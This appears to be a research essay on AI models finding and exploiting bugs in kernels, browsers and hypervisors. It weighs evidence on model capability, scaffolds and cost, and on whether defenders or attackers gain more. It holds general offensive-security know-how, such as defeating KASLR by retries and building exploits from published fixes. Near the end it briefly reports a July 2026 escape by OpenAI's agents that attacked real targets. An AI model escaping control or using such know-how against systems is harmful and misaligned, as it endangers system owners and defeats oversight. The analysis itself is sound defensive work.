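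KASLR hides where the kernel sits in memory, so it stops an attacker only until another bug reveals that location. Mythos Preview's Linux exploit chains often included such a bug, and the model also found a case in which the kernel exposes an address by design. When an attacker can safely retry a bug, KASLR is more of a delay than a hard barrier. In the Multipath TCP attack, defeating it took 48 minutes of repeated attempts.

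W^X stopped the attacker from running new code in the kernel in both the FreeBSD exploit and the remote Linux exploit. The attacker still got root access by stringing together code that was already there.

Layers that each require a separate bug have held up better. Calif reports that Claude needed hours to exploit Ladybird, a young browser that lacks most such layers. In Safari, three independent layers would each have stopped the same exploit: the Gigacage, the process sandbox, and a processor feature that rejects forged code addresses. The strength of this design depends on how many bugs remain in each layer.

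## Do stronger models find more isolation bugs?

Stronger models probably do find more bugs in isolation code, but the evidence that they exploit more bugs is much better. OpenAI's count of exploitable Linux flaws rose from 24 in June 2026 to 948 in October. OpenAI had a stronger model by October, but it may also have had a bigger budget, better tools and a different way of counting. Simple probability helps separate these causes.

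### Better odds or more attempts

A language model can read the same code twice and give two different answers. Suppose one run has probability pᵢ of finding a particular bug, called bug i. The run misses the bug with probability 1 − pᵢ, and n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore

1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

Adding this up over every bug in the code gives the number of different bugs that the search should find on average.

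More spending raises n, the number of runs, and a better model raises pᵢ, the chance that a single run finds bug i. When pᵢ is small, doubling it has nearly the same effect as doubling n, so a model that is twice as likely to find each bug is worth about as much as twice the budget. A better model matters most when it can find bugs for which the old model's pᵢ is zero, because the old model would miss those however often it ran.

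### Heelan's hundred runs

In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan measured these odds for a bug in ksmbd, a file-sharing server inside the Linux kernel. When a client that was already logged in tried to log in again, the server could release its record of the user and then keep using it. Heelan had found the bug by hand. He writes in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* that he gave each model about 3,300 lines of relevant code and asked it to look for this type of error. The models had no tools and couldn't run anything.

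| Model | Runs that found the bug, out of 100 | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 8 | 36 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 99 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | unknown |

The last column comes from the formula. With o3, the chance of missing the bug 36 times in a row is 0.92³⁶, or just under 5%. On these numbers, switching from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 raises the chance of finding the bug as much as making 2.75 times as many runs with Sonnet.

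The numbers are rough, though. After 8 successes in 100 runs, o3's chance of finding the bug in a single run could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%, so a 95% chance of finding it at least once could take between about 20 and 75 runs. If o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were equally good, a gap as wide as 8 to 3 would still appear about one time in five. The gap between o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is much harder to explain by luck. Claude 3.5 Sonnet might still be able to find the bug despite its zero successes, because a model with a 3% chance per run would fail 100 times in a row about one time in 20.

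Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code covering all of the server's commands, and it found the bug in only 1 of 100 runs. At that rate, o3 would need 299 runs for a 95% chance of finding the bug at least once. The choice of code therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the choice between o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In some of the runs with the larger input, o3 reported a similar bug that Heelan hadn't known about, in the code that logs users off. The smaller input apparently left that code out, so o3 couldn't have found the bug there. A scaffold that picks out small pieces of code can make some bugs much easier to find and others impossible to find.

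More runs also produce more false reports, which a person or a program has to separate from the correct ones. With the smaller input, o3 made 28 false reports and 8 correct ones, so 36 runs would produce about ten false reports and three correct ones. With the larger input, Heelan put the ratio at about 50 false reports to one correct.

### What money buys by itself

Fuzzing provides good data on what happens when the search method stays the same and only the computing power grows. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) analysed more than four years of processor time spent on almost 300 open-source programs. Twice as many machines could find the same bugs in half the time. Finding additional bugs took far more computing power, and each new one in a 24-hour campaign might require doubling the number of machines again.

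The formula predicts this when some bugs are much easier to find than others, because the first runs find the easy ones and later runs mostly find them again.

*SyzRetrospector* (2024), a study of Google's syzbot service, also distinguishes how fast a fuzzer finds bugs from which bugs it can find. More computing power speeds up the search, but new sanitizers caused a jump in what the fuzzer could find because they let it report some errors it previously had no chance of reporting. A better language model might similarly make it possible to find bugs that earlier models couldn't recognize.

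*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the distinction mathematically, with one number for a searcher's initial speed and another for how quickly new bugs become harder to find. In its projections, the simplest fuzzers stop finding anything after a few months, while more creative searchers are still finding bugs ten years later. But according to the paper, real software has a finite number of bugs, so even a creative searcher must slow down eventually.

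If OpenAI had only spent more money on Linux, each additional flaw should have cost more than the last. The opposite happened.

### OpenAI's three Linux results

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced the first result in June. Enter.co's *OpenAI* gives the figures for July, and Help Net Security gives those for October. All three count flaws for which agents wrote an exploit that gives an ordinary user root access.

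| Month | Model | Flaws | Cost | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 24 | not given | unknown |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 166 | $513,690 | $3,095 |
| October 2026 | unreleased model | 948 | $1,213,430 | $1,280 |

From July to October, OpenAI's spending grew by a factor of 2.4 and the number of flaws it found by a factor of 5.7. If the July search had continued at the same rate of flaws per dollar, it would have found about 390 flaws on the October budget. Böhme and Falk's work suggests that it would have found fewer. OpenAI found 2.4 times as many as 390, so something besides the budget must have improved, unless the July run happened to stop before it reached the buggiest code.

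The new model is the obvious explanation, but the scaffold may also have improved. According to Enter.co, the agents audited 5,034 targets in October, which works out at about 560 lines each. Heelan's experiment suggests that using small, well-chosen pieces of code can make a big difference to the results. It is unclear how the July run divided the kernel.

The kernel had also changed. The October run used the latest version, which would have contained some new bugs and lacked some that developers had fixed since July. The costs are based on list prices for using the models, so a lower price per run would reduce the cost per flaw even if the model were no better at finding flaws.

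The July and October totals may also follow different counting rules. The October total leaves out duplicate exploits for the same flaw. If the July total includes them, the real improvement was larger than the table shows.

The June figure is the hardest to compare. OpenAI said then that its model had identified "hundreds of issues" in Linux, and that the 24 were among those for which it had automatically generated a demonstration. In October the agents reported 2,308 suspected bugs. If "hundreds" means 200 to 999, suspected bugs increased 2- to 12-fold, while exploits increased 40-fold. Most of the growth since June therefore seems to have come from turning a larger share of bugs into exploits, either because the models got better at it or because OpenAI put more effort into it.

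An outside test also suggests that the model accounts for only part of the rise between June and July. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the July result. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes 197 challenges on current, real software and hardware. Each run of a challenge starts from the same configuration with the same goal, and nobody tells the model where to look.

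GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of the challenges, and Irregular considered it only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5 overall. GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe vulnerabilities, at a similar or slightly lower cost per success. Yet OpenAI's count of Linux bugs rose sevenfold between a specialised version of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of the increase probably came from more spending or a better scaffold. But Irregular's challenges require a complete attack on a well-defended system, so a model could get better at finding kernel bugs without doing much better on them.

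Irregular's test doesn't cover the unreleased model that OpenAI used in October. TechRadar compared OpenAI's report on that run to "guerilla marketing" for the model. OpenAI had a reason to highlight a favourable comparison, but the cost per flaw fell so much that the model probably caused part of the drop.

### One run at each of 7,000 entry points

Anthropic published a comparison that at least holds the number of runs fixed. Carlini and colleagues took about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz and ran each model once at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, which are places where a test can feed input into a program. They graded the worst crash from each run from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (full control over what the program does next).

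| Model | Grades 1 and 2 | Grades 3 and 4 | Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | about 250 to 275 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 595 | a handful | 10 |

Mythos Preview caused simple crashes, those in the lowest two grades, in 8.5% of runs, compared with about 4% for the older models. The improvement was much larger for severe crashes, with Mythos Preview taking full control of ten programs and the older models taking control of none.

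The models had the same number of runs, but Mythos Preview's runs probably cost more than Opus 4.6's. Stanislav Fort, whose company AISLE sells an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, says that Mythos Preview costs several times as much to use. For the same money, Opus 4.6 might have produced as many simple crashes as Mythos Preview.

A single run can't show whether Opus 4.6 would have matched Mythos Preview with more attempts. If Opus 4.6 has a 4% chance of success at every entry point, two or three runs would match one run of Mythos Preview. But if it always succeeds at 4% of the entry points and never at the others, extra runs would find nothing new. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and Anthropic would have to repeat the runs to find out.

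These projects are mostly ordinary programs and libraries, so the result is only indirect evidence about isolation code. Kernels and browsers take more work to set up and test, which might give a stronger model a bigger advantage.

### Exploiting has improved more clearly than finding

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence on Anthropic's Mythos models. It combines about 15 benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can build exploits, and places Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The uncertainty is wide, from 3 to 13 months, but even the low end is a clear gain.

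Epoch AI was much less sure that stronger models find more bugs. It counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations had disclosed. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the partners could afford far more runs. Earlier models might have found many of the same bugs with the same budget.

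Epoch AI also discusses curl, whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl and made four false reports. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had. This suggests that a stronger model doesn't always find many new bugs. But curl is one of the most heavily audited programs, and a kernel has far more code that nobody has examined as closely.

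Epoch AI did find that Mythos Preview made fewer false reports than earlier models and judged severity better, partly because it could often write an exploit to check whether a bug was real. An organisation short of reviewers could therefore fix more bugs even if the model found no more of them.

In a related Anthropic test, Claude Mythos 5 triggered a crash in 80% of attempts, Mythos Preview in 76.7% and Opus 4.8 in 61.5%, according to Epoch AI. If Opus 4.8's attempts were independent, at least one of two attempts would succeed 85% of the time, which is more often than a single attempt by Mythos 5. The rates are so much higher than those from the 7,000 entry points that the conditions must have been very different.

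OpenAI's benchmark scores follow the same pattern. On SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether a model can find a vulnerability and demonstrate it, OpenAI reported 69.8% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 63.1% for GPT-5.5. On ExploitGym, where the model starts with a known bug and tries to exploit it, the scores were 39.5% and 26%. In relative terms, the specialised model scored about 11% higher at finding bugs and about 52% higher at exploiting them. It also refuses fewer requests, which may explain part of both gaps.

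Firefox is the best evidence for a large gain in finding bugs at an isolation boundary. Mozilla's monthly total of security fixes rose from about 25 to about 65 in February and March 2026, when it had a scaffold and Opus 4.6 but not yet Mythos Preview, and then jumped to 423 in April. From this rough comparison, 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* concludes that the scaffold and the new model were both large factors.

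Stronger models do seem to find more isolation bugs, since the April increase in Firefox fixes is too large to dismiss. But monthly fixes are a poor measure of a model's ability. Mozilla may have made many more runs in April and assigned more engineers to fix the bugs, and Mythos Preview may have searched some Firefox code that no model had searched before.

### Small models and famous bugs

A stronger model adds little if cheap models can find the same bugs. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* says the main dispute over Mythos Preview is whether they can, because Anthropic's case for restricting the model fails if older models can do largely the same things.

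In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested the claim on two of Anthropic's best-known discoveries. He gave eight small or inexpensive models the faulty function from FreeBSD's file-sharing server, and all eight detected the buffer overflow. The smallest cost 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments). The 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD was much harder. Only GPT-OSS-120b identified the whole problem, and Kimi K2 identified much of it. Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD, labelled the OpenBSD code robust.

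Fort did much of the searching by isolating the right function in each case. For FreeBSD, Fort also told the models that the function handles network data and which length value an attacker controls. Mythos Preview had to find the function in a whole operating system. Fort acknowledges this and says that the tests don't show that small models could find and exploit the bug from start to finish.

In a follow-up, six of the models each assessed the faulty FreeBSD function and the repaired version three times. They reported a vulnerability in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. A warning from these models was therefore weak evidence of a bug. At that rate, a scan of 1,000 functions, one of them faulty, would produce more than 600 false alarms, though the real number would probably be lower because most functions would look less suspicious than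 this one. GPT-OSS-120b made no mistakes on either version.

Fort argues that cheap models can make up for their weaknesses by searching everywhere, as long as a good scaffold checks their reports. AISLE's own record supports this better than the FreeBSD test does. Since mid-2025 its system, which uses models from several companies, has found more than 180 new vulnerabilities with CVE numbers in over 30 projects, and outsiders confirmed them. Finding many real bugs therefore doesn't require a restricted model, but the record doesn't show how many more a stronger model would find in the same scaffold.

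Fort also concludes that ability doesn't rise smoothly with a model's size, because the ranking changed from one task to the next. That may be true, but on the OpenBSD bug each model gave only one answer. In Heelan's experiment o3 failed in 92 of 100 runs, so with one answer per model it would usually have ranked no higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a second replication with results similar to Fort's. Neither replication rules out that Mythos Preview is better at building exploits.

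### Are the easy bugs running out?

Fixes leave fewer bugs to find, and the easiest ones tend to be found first. A new model may therefore find fewer bugs than its predecessor did, even though it is better at searching. This could explain the curl result just as well as a lack of improvement in Mythos Preview could.

Researchers haven't settled whether searching noticeably depletes the supply of bugs. Lbath and colleagues cite one study that found no clear depletion in mature software and another that found a decline in OpenBSD after years of audits. Their own analysis of public records shows no sign of exhaustion so far. From July to October 2026, severe bugs at least ten years old were reported at 6 to 11 times the 2025 monthly rate.

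That figure covers only bugs whose age is known, which is most of those in the Linux kernel but only 2 to 3% of the rest. It also doesn't show that better models were responsible. Vulnerability reports of all kinds more than doubled in 2026, and the number of people and organisations credited with them rose 2.6 times. That many more searchers would have found more old bugs even with the models of 2025.

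The kernel's history suggests that one kind of searcher can run out of bugs while another still finds many. *SyzRetrospector* reports that by 2022, developers had introduced most of the bugs syzbot found that same year. The fuzzer had apparently found most of the older bugs it could reach. The study nevertheless suggests that many more may have been hidden, for example behind system calls the fuzzer had no description for. OpenAI's agents have since found hundreds of exploitable flaws in the same kernel.

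A search by a strong model can also miss serious bugs. The worst bug from Anthropic's 1,000 runs on OpenBSD only let an attacker crash the machine. In June, OpenAI announced that its models had found a 23-year-old bug in the OpenBSD kernel that could give an ordinary user root access. Anthropic may have found it too, since it didn't describe several dozen less serious findings. If it didn't find the bug, either 1,000 runs were too few or the two companies' models are good at finding different kinds of bugs.

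Programmers also keep adding bugs. OpenAI reported five exploitable vulnerabilities in V8 in June, and its researchers had found three of them within days of their being added. An active project like Linux or Chrome will therefore always have some bugs that are easy to find, although a maintainer who checks every change could keep the number small.

OpenAI's cost per flaw fell between July and October, which suggests that its methods improved faster than the supply of Linux bugs shrank. If the company repeats the search with the same model and scaffold after developers have fixed most of the 948 flaws, a sharp rise in cost per flaw would be good evidence that the supply is running out.

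### What a controlled test would hold fixed

To measure the effect of the model alone, testers would give several generations of models the same kernel version, configuration, list of code to search, tools and prompts. A scaffold that suits one model may hold another back, so it would be better to test every model in at least two. Irregular reports each model's result with its best scaffold, which is a good way to measure the danger but can't separate the model's effect from the scaffold's.

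The testers would also have to compare results for equal spending as well as for an equal number of runs, which favours expensive models. It would be most useful to spend several times as much on the older model as on the new one. If the older model then finds the same bugs, the new model is only more efficient. Any bugs that the older model still misses after many runs are probably ones that only the new model can find. This test requires repeated runs on each piece of code, as in Heelan's experiment.

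Testers should score finding bugs separately from exploiting them. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) describes a suitable design for ordinary programs. Each agent receives the source code, a target program and an entry point, but no description of the bug. Any crash counts as a success, even one from a bug the testers didn't know about. A second score counts only inputs that crash the vulnerable version and run normally on the repaired one. For a kernel, testers could count every bug that an independent check confirms, whether or not an agent can exploit it, and group duplicates by the same rule for all models.

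Some of the code should have no known bug, to measure false alarms. The known bugs should be more recent than the models' training data, which might otherwise contain the answers.

*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) comes close to this design for the Linux kernel, though it tests whether a model can reproduce known bugs. It ran two model settings on the same 100 cases. The stronger setting reproduced 56 bugs and the weaker one 47. The stronger setting also cost less, averaging $4.00 per case compared with $4.70. Each setting had only one attempt per case, so the difference of nine bugs could be due to chance.

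A test on unknown kernel bugs would cost more, but a company such as OpenAI could easily afford it. The October run cost about $240 for each of its 5,034 targets. Testing a random tenth of those targets would cost about $121,000 per model. At October's rate, the sample would contain about 95 exploitable flaws, which is enough to distinguish a doubling in the number of flaws found from chance.

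## Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Going by the public record, defenders have gained more from AI than attackers so far. They have used it to fix thousands of bugs, while few documented attacks have relied on a bug that AI found. But a fix protects a machine only after someone installs it, and AI has made it quicker to turn a published fix into an exploit. Which side gains more at each isolation boundary therefore depends heavily on how fast updates arrive, which puts Chrome in a much better position than most Linux servers.

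### What favours defenders

Software makers can search code for bugs before anyone runs it. Google has models check changes to Chrome as developers submit them, partly to catch code that was safe until someone made a small, unrelated change elsewhere. A bug stopped by these checks never reaches users, so it is of little use to an attacker.

One patch also takes a kernel bug away from every attacker who has found it, including those the kernel's developers have never heard of. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, RAND Corporation, 2017) examined more than 200 zero-day exploits and put their average life at 6.9 years. Constant AI searches of the same code should shorten that. For example, KyleBot reported the kernel flaw that Jia Jie was saving for a contest.

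Defenders can also get the strongest models first. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release publicly and, through Project Glasswing, gave it to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon's cloud division. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, David Lie and the security expert Bruce Schneier call it sensible to start with the makers of widely used software, who can then patch it before attackers catch up.

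Schneier and Lie worry more about industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banking software, which Anthropic's engineers lack the specialist knowledge to audit. An attacker with that knowledge could use a strong model very effectively. Schneier and Lie want Anthropic to give academics and specialists access too, and to publish more data, such as the model's false alarm rate. Their objection matters more for medical and industrial devices that run an old kernel and seldom get updates than for most isolation boundaries, because Chrome, Windows and Linux are the kind of software Glasswing covers.

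### What favours attackers

An attacker needs only one bug that the defenders missed. Suppose that defenders have fixed a share d of the usable bugs at a boundary, and that an attacker had independently found m of those bugs. Each of the attacker's bugs has a probability d of being among the fixed ones, so the attacker loses all of them with probability

dᵐ

If defenders have fixed 90% of the bugs, an attacker with one bug has a 90% chance of losing it, but an attacker with ten has only about a 35% chance of losing them all. Defenders would have to fix about 99% of the bugs to raise that chance to 90%.

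Layers improve the defenders' odds. An attacker who has to cross three boundaries fails if defenders fix all of the attacker's bugs at any one of them. If the attacker holds ten bugs at each boundary, defenders who fix 90% of the bugs at every boundary stop the attack about 72% of the time.

A fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new code, work out the bug and attack unpatched machines. Models are already good at this. GPT-5.6 Sol took three days to study V8's recent fixes and build a renderer exploit, and Mythos Preview needed less than a day to write one of its Linux exploits from a list of known bugs. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI expects that within a few years even weaker models may be able to write exploits for publicly known bugs.

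Many machines get updates far more slowly than that. The best measurement covers PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, rather than isolation code. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* tracked 87,865 websites after PHP's developers fixed a serious flaw in October 2026. Within two days, 96% of sites whose hosting company installed updates for them reported a fixed version, compared with 13% of sites on cloud servers whose owners install their own updates. After two weeks, the share on those cloud servers was 23%. The true share may be higher, because some Linux distributions can fix PHP without changing its version number. Five days after the fix, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaw as used in attacks.

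Installing fixes quickly has risks too. IPinfo mentions a November outage that lasted days on the internal network of the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency. The Director of National Intelligence said that patching had kept some systems from coming back up.

### Do attackers and defenders find the same bugs?

The dᵐ calculation assumes that the attacker's bugs are a random sample. If both sides use similar models, defenders are more likely to have found the attacker's bugs too. Suppose defenders have fixed 30% of all the bugs in a kernel, but 99% of those that current models can find. An attacker with ten bugs found by such a model would lose all ten about 90% of the time, while an attacker with ten bugs chosen at random would almost never lose them all.

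Until the fix ships, though, the same overlap helps attackers, because someone else may find the bug and use it. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, noted that AI tools had identified several security bugs that a different researcher later found independently. They now plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up.

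Studies from before language models found modest overlap in the bugs that different groups find. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of a private collection of zero-days within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) put the figure at 15 to 20% a year, using public records for browsers, Android and other open-source software. The data may explain part of the difference, since people who collect zero-days probably prefer bugs that others are unlikely to notice.

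OpenAI's October search of Linux suggests that different people now find the same flaws much more often. Ten days after the search began, kernel developers had patched 61 of the 948 flaws, had patches staged for another 43 and were dealing with public reports of 299 more. If other people found all 403, the overlap was 43%. It may have been lower, because some of the patches and discussions may have come from OpenAI's own reports to the developers. But TechRadar says that maintainers had already patched the 61, which alone are 6% of the set, about the same share as Ablon and Bogart's collection lost in a year.

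Help Net Security and TechRadar both count these bugs among the 948. That seems more likely to be right than Hackaday's reading, in which the figures refer to fixes and discussions of bugs outside OpenAI's set. If Hackaday is right, the figures show nothing about overlap.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports that 1,654 (23%) of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public register of Glasswing findings are duplicates. This is weaker evidence because it is unclear how many duplicate an outsider's report rather than another of Anthropic's own.

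Even when attackers and defenders find mostly the same bugs, attackers can still find some that defenders miss. Mythos, for example, missed Bad Epoll in kernel code it had reviewed. Defenders will find it much harder to pre-empt an attacker who finds bugs in an unusual way than one who runs a popular model on the same files as everyone else.

### The work of fixing

Someone has to judge every report before a bug gets fixed. The Linux kernel's security mailing list used to receive two or three reports a week and now gets five to ten a day, according to a summary of an InfoQ article on daily.dev. That is at least an elevenfold increase. Kernel maintainers confirm that the reports used to be AI-generated noise but are now mostly real problems, so they can't ignore the extra volume. At that rate, the 545 flaws that apparently only OpenAI knew about would equal two to four months of reports.

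Disclosures have risen well beyond the kernel. Google's threat-intelligence group counted 5,045 vulnerabilities disclosed in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to the Indian Express. IPinfo puts October and November at more than 17,000 each, about four times the monthly average for 2025. Large companies have partly kept up. Microsoft's November update fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. Over 500 of those November fixes were for vulnerabilities that let an attacker gain higher privileges.

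Volunteers have a harder time, as Górny (2026) describes for the Linux distribution Gentoo in *The next circle of security hell*. After discarding the junk reports, maintainers still have to work out how much each bug matters and whether the proposed fix is correct or breaks something else. They may decide that a report describes no real vulnerability, but by then it often has a CVE number, and security scanners keep flagging it until somebody changes the code.

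Project Glasswing shows how far fixes can fall behind discoveries. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's register as of 2 November. Of the 5,276 findings that Anthropic had confirmed as real and distinct, the register listed 217 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard gave 629 known patches on the same date, so the register may be out of date. By either count, at least 88% of the findings had no known fix. Since September, Anthropic had added 4,613 entries and marked only 15 as fixed.

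A bug can be important even if it is fixed slowly, though Garrity calls the findings "underwhelming". Anthropic blames part of the delay on its own reviewers. By 8 October it had checked by hand about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. It has since launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a search of their own project and judge the results themselves. It has also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything at once.

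Reporting AI-discovered bugs before checking them gets them to maintainers sooner but leaves maintainers with more of the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, said in November that he had received 45 reports through Anthropic's Glasswing project. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were low severity. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its findings are real. Curl may be an unusually hard case because so many people and tools have already searched it, and it is unclear whether Anthropic had checked these reports before sending them.

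People who find bugs can do more of the checking and fixing themselves. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports that in the first week of OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, engineers submitted 64 pull requests, or proposed code changes, and 51 issues to 19 projects. Maintainers still have to review a proposed fix, which can be wrong even when it passes every test, but they don't have to write one from scratch.

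AI can also speed up the preparation. OpenAI reports that engineers at Trail of Bits used GPT-5.5-Cyber to set up a fuzzing lab with dozens of entry points in less than a day, a job they estimate would normally take several weeks. An attacker could build the same lab but can stop after finding one good bug, while a maintainer has to deal with everything the lab finds.

### Chrome

Google controls nearly every step between a bug report and a repaired browser, and has automated many of them. Its triage system discards spam and duplicates, reproduces bugs, estimates their severity and assigns them to developers. Google estimates that this saves developers hundreds of hours a month. One agent then writes several possible fixes, a second judges them, and others write tests. A developer reviews the result.

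Chromium's source code is public, so attackers can study a fix as soon as it is committed. A change to the main code normally takes weeks to reach the version most people use. Google shortens this delay, known as the patch gap, by copying security fixes straight into the current version, depending on their severity. Google says that triage, fixing, testing and release now take one to two days.

Chrome gets weekly security updates, and Google is testing two a week. If fixes become ready at random times, the change would cut their average wait for the next update from 3.5 days to less than two. This matters because a model can build a renderer exploit from published fixes in three days.

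The last delay depends on users. Chrome downloads updates in the background but applies them only when it restarts, and people put off restarting because it interrupts their work. Google says this wait can add significantly to the risk but gives no figure for how long it lasts. On Macs, Chrome 150 and later restart by themselves when an update is ready and no windows are open.

Google is also developing a way to replace parts of the browser, such as the renderer and GPU processes, while it runs. A fix in the browser process, where many sandbox escapes happen, would apparently still need a full restart.

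The Chrome team believes that defenders have the advantage and can keep it if they ship fixes faster than attackers can use them. That is plausible for Chrome itself but less convincing for other applications that contain a copy of Chromium, such as Discord, because their makers have to adopt each fix separately. Chrome also has to adopt fixes to code written by others. It and related projects depend on more than 2,300 outside components, and Google only began moving them all to automatic updates this year.

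### Linux

No single organisation controls how a Linux kernel fix reaches users. Kernel developers first repair the main source, which makes the fix public, and then copy the change into older versions that they still support. Each distribution then builds and tests its own kernel, and the owner of each machine has to install it and usually reboot.

Three serious flaws from autumn 2026 show how long the middle of this process can take. The first and third let a guest attack its host, and a Claude model wrote a remote exploit for the second.

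| Flaw | Fix available | Distributions still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| PwnEscape | 8 October, in the kernel's networking code | SUSE and Ubuntu, for some kernels, at the end of October |
| Multipath TCP flaw | mid-October, in the stable kernels | Ubuntu and Red Hat, on 31 October |
| KVM escape on AMD processors | 17 November, in the stable kernels | Debian 12 and Ubuntu, on 25 November |

The gap was about three weeks in the first case, two weeks in the second and at least eight days in the third, before any owner had to act. The details of the third flaw come from TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-99312 KVM Escape & NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288*. Debian 13 already had that fix on 25 November but Debian 12 did not, so some users of a distribution can wait longer than others.

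Administrators can sometimes protect a machine before they have a new kernel. They could switch off Multipath TCP and restart the programs that used it. Red Hat and AlmaLinux also published firewall rules to drop packets with a rare IPv4 feature the attack needed. Such workarounds depend on someone knowing about the flaw and finding a feature the machine can do without.

Sometimes a fix never reaches the released version. The researcher Roi Nisimi calls these cases "backport gaps", and Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, says that searching for them used to be very hard and is now very easy. Maintainers can search for fixes they forgot to copy, but attackers can use the same search to find vulnerabilities that someone else has already identified and explained.

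OpenAI's Linux results give a rough value for d of 11%, because 104 of the 948 flaws had a patch or a staged patch after ten days. An attacker who held one of the 948 at random would have had an 11% chance of losing it to a patch, and one who held two would have had about a 1% chance of losing both. These figures are for a machine that gets every patch as soon as it exists, so the chances were lower on real machines. They have probably risen since, because OpenAI has sent hundreds of reports and patches, starting with the most serious flaws at the kernel developers' suggestion.

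### Hypervisor hosts

Vercel publicly confirmed the PwnEscape bug before hosting companies knew what to fix, Cybernews reported. Developers had the fix in the main kernel by 14 October and copied it into at least seven supported kernel series. By the end of the month, according to iTnews, Amazon Linux, Debian and the virtual machine platform Proxmox had shipped repaired kernels. Red Hat had done so for some products.

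A customer could do nothing about the flaw from inside a guest. The operator had to install a new kernel on the host and reboot it, which interrupts every virtual machine there unless the operator moves them first. The German hosting company Netcup began rebooting its servers. Clubic reports that Hetzner, another German hosting company, first installed a temporary filter using a Linux feature that can block certain behaviour in a running kernel. Such a filter gives an operator time to plan the reboots, though attackers may find a way round it.

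Central control should help, as it did with PHP. When a hosting company patches a server, it protects every customer on that server, including those who never install updates. But rebooting a host is far more disruptive than updating PHP, so the 96% that managed PHP hosts reached in two days is probably too optimistic for hypervisors. There is no public count of how many KVM hosts received the PwnEscape fix or when.

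Operators may also have to repeat the work soon afterwards. The November flaw let someone with root access in a guest read and write the memory of an AMD host that had nested virtualization turned on. Researchers used it to read about 127 GB of memory on a host at the cloud company DigitalOcean. Oren Yomtov of Terra Security found the flaw, and TecAdmin doesn't mention any use of AI. Operators who didn't need nested virtualization could turn it off, but the others needed another new kernel a few weeks after PwnEscape.

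That flaw came from an incomplete fix for another vulnerability in 2022. PwnEscape's fix is also provisional, with a fuller check still to come. The share of bugs marked as fixed can therefore overstate the share that defenders have removed.

### What attackers have done with AI

The clearest known attack with an AI-found zero-day was the July 2026 escape by OpenAI's agents, which involved no human attacker. The agents' targets apparently included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The case shows that current models can find a zero-day and use it against real targets.

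Evidence about criminals and spies is less direct. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says AI tools have "almost certainly" increased the discovery of zero-days, according to Enter.co. Google's Project Zero says AI has made attackers faster at finding and exploiting flaws. Both organisations see more than they can publish, but neither statement includes details of an attack that outsiders could check.

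The security researcher Marcus Hutchins saw scans, some through Russian VPNs, that appeared to be searching specifically for the Multipath TCP flaw. He also found about 2.1 million servers that accept Multipath TCP connections on the usual port for secure websites. Hackaday had seen no mass exploitation by 6 November. The scans began after the fix was public, so any attack that followed would be an N-day attack on a bug reported by an AI company, whether or not the attackers used AI.

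In another case, a group appears to have used AI for an easier task, writing part or all of a backdoor. In November, the group broke into decoy machines through a flaw in some installations of OpenSSH and installed the backdoor. The flaw let anyone log in to certain accounts by entering a long enough password, so the group hardly needed a model to exploit it. CISA gave US federal agencies three days to patch the flaw.

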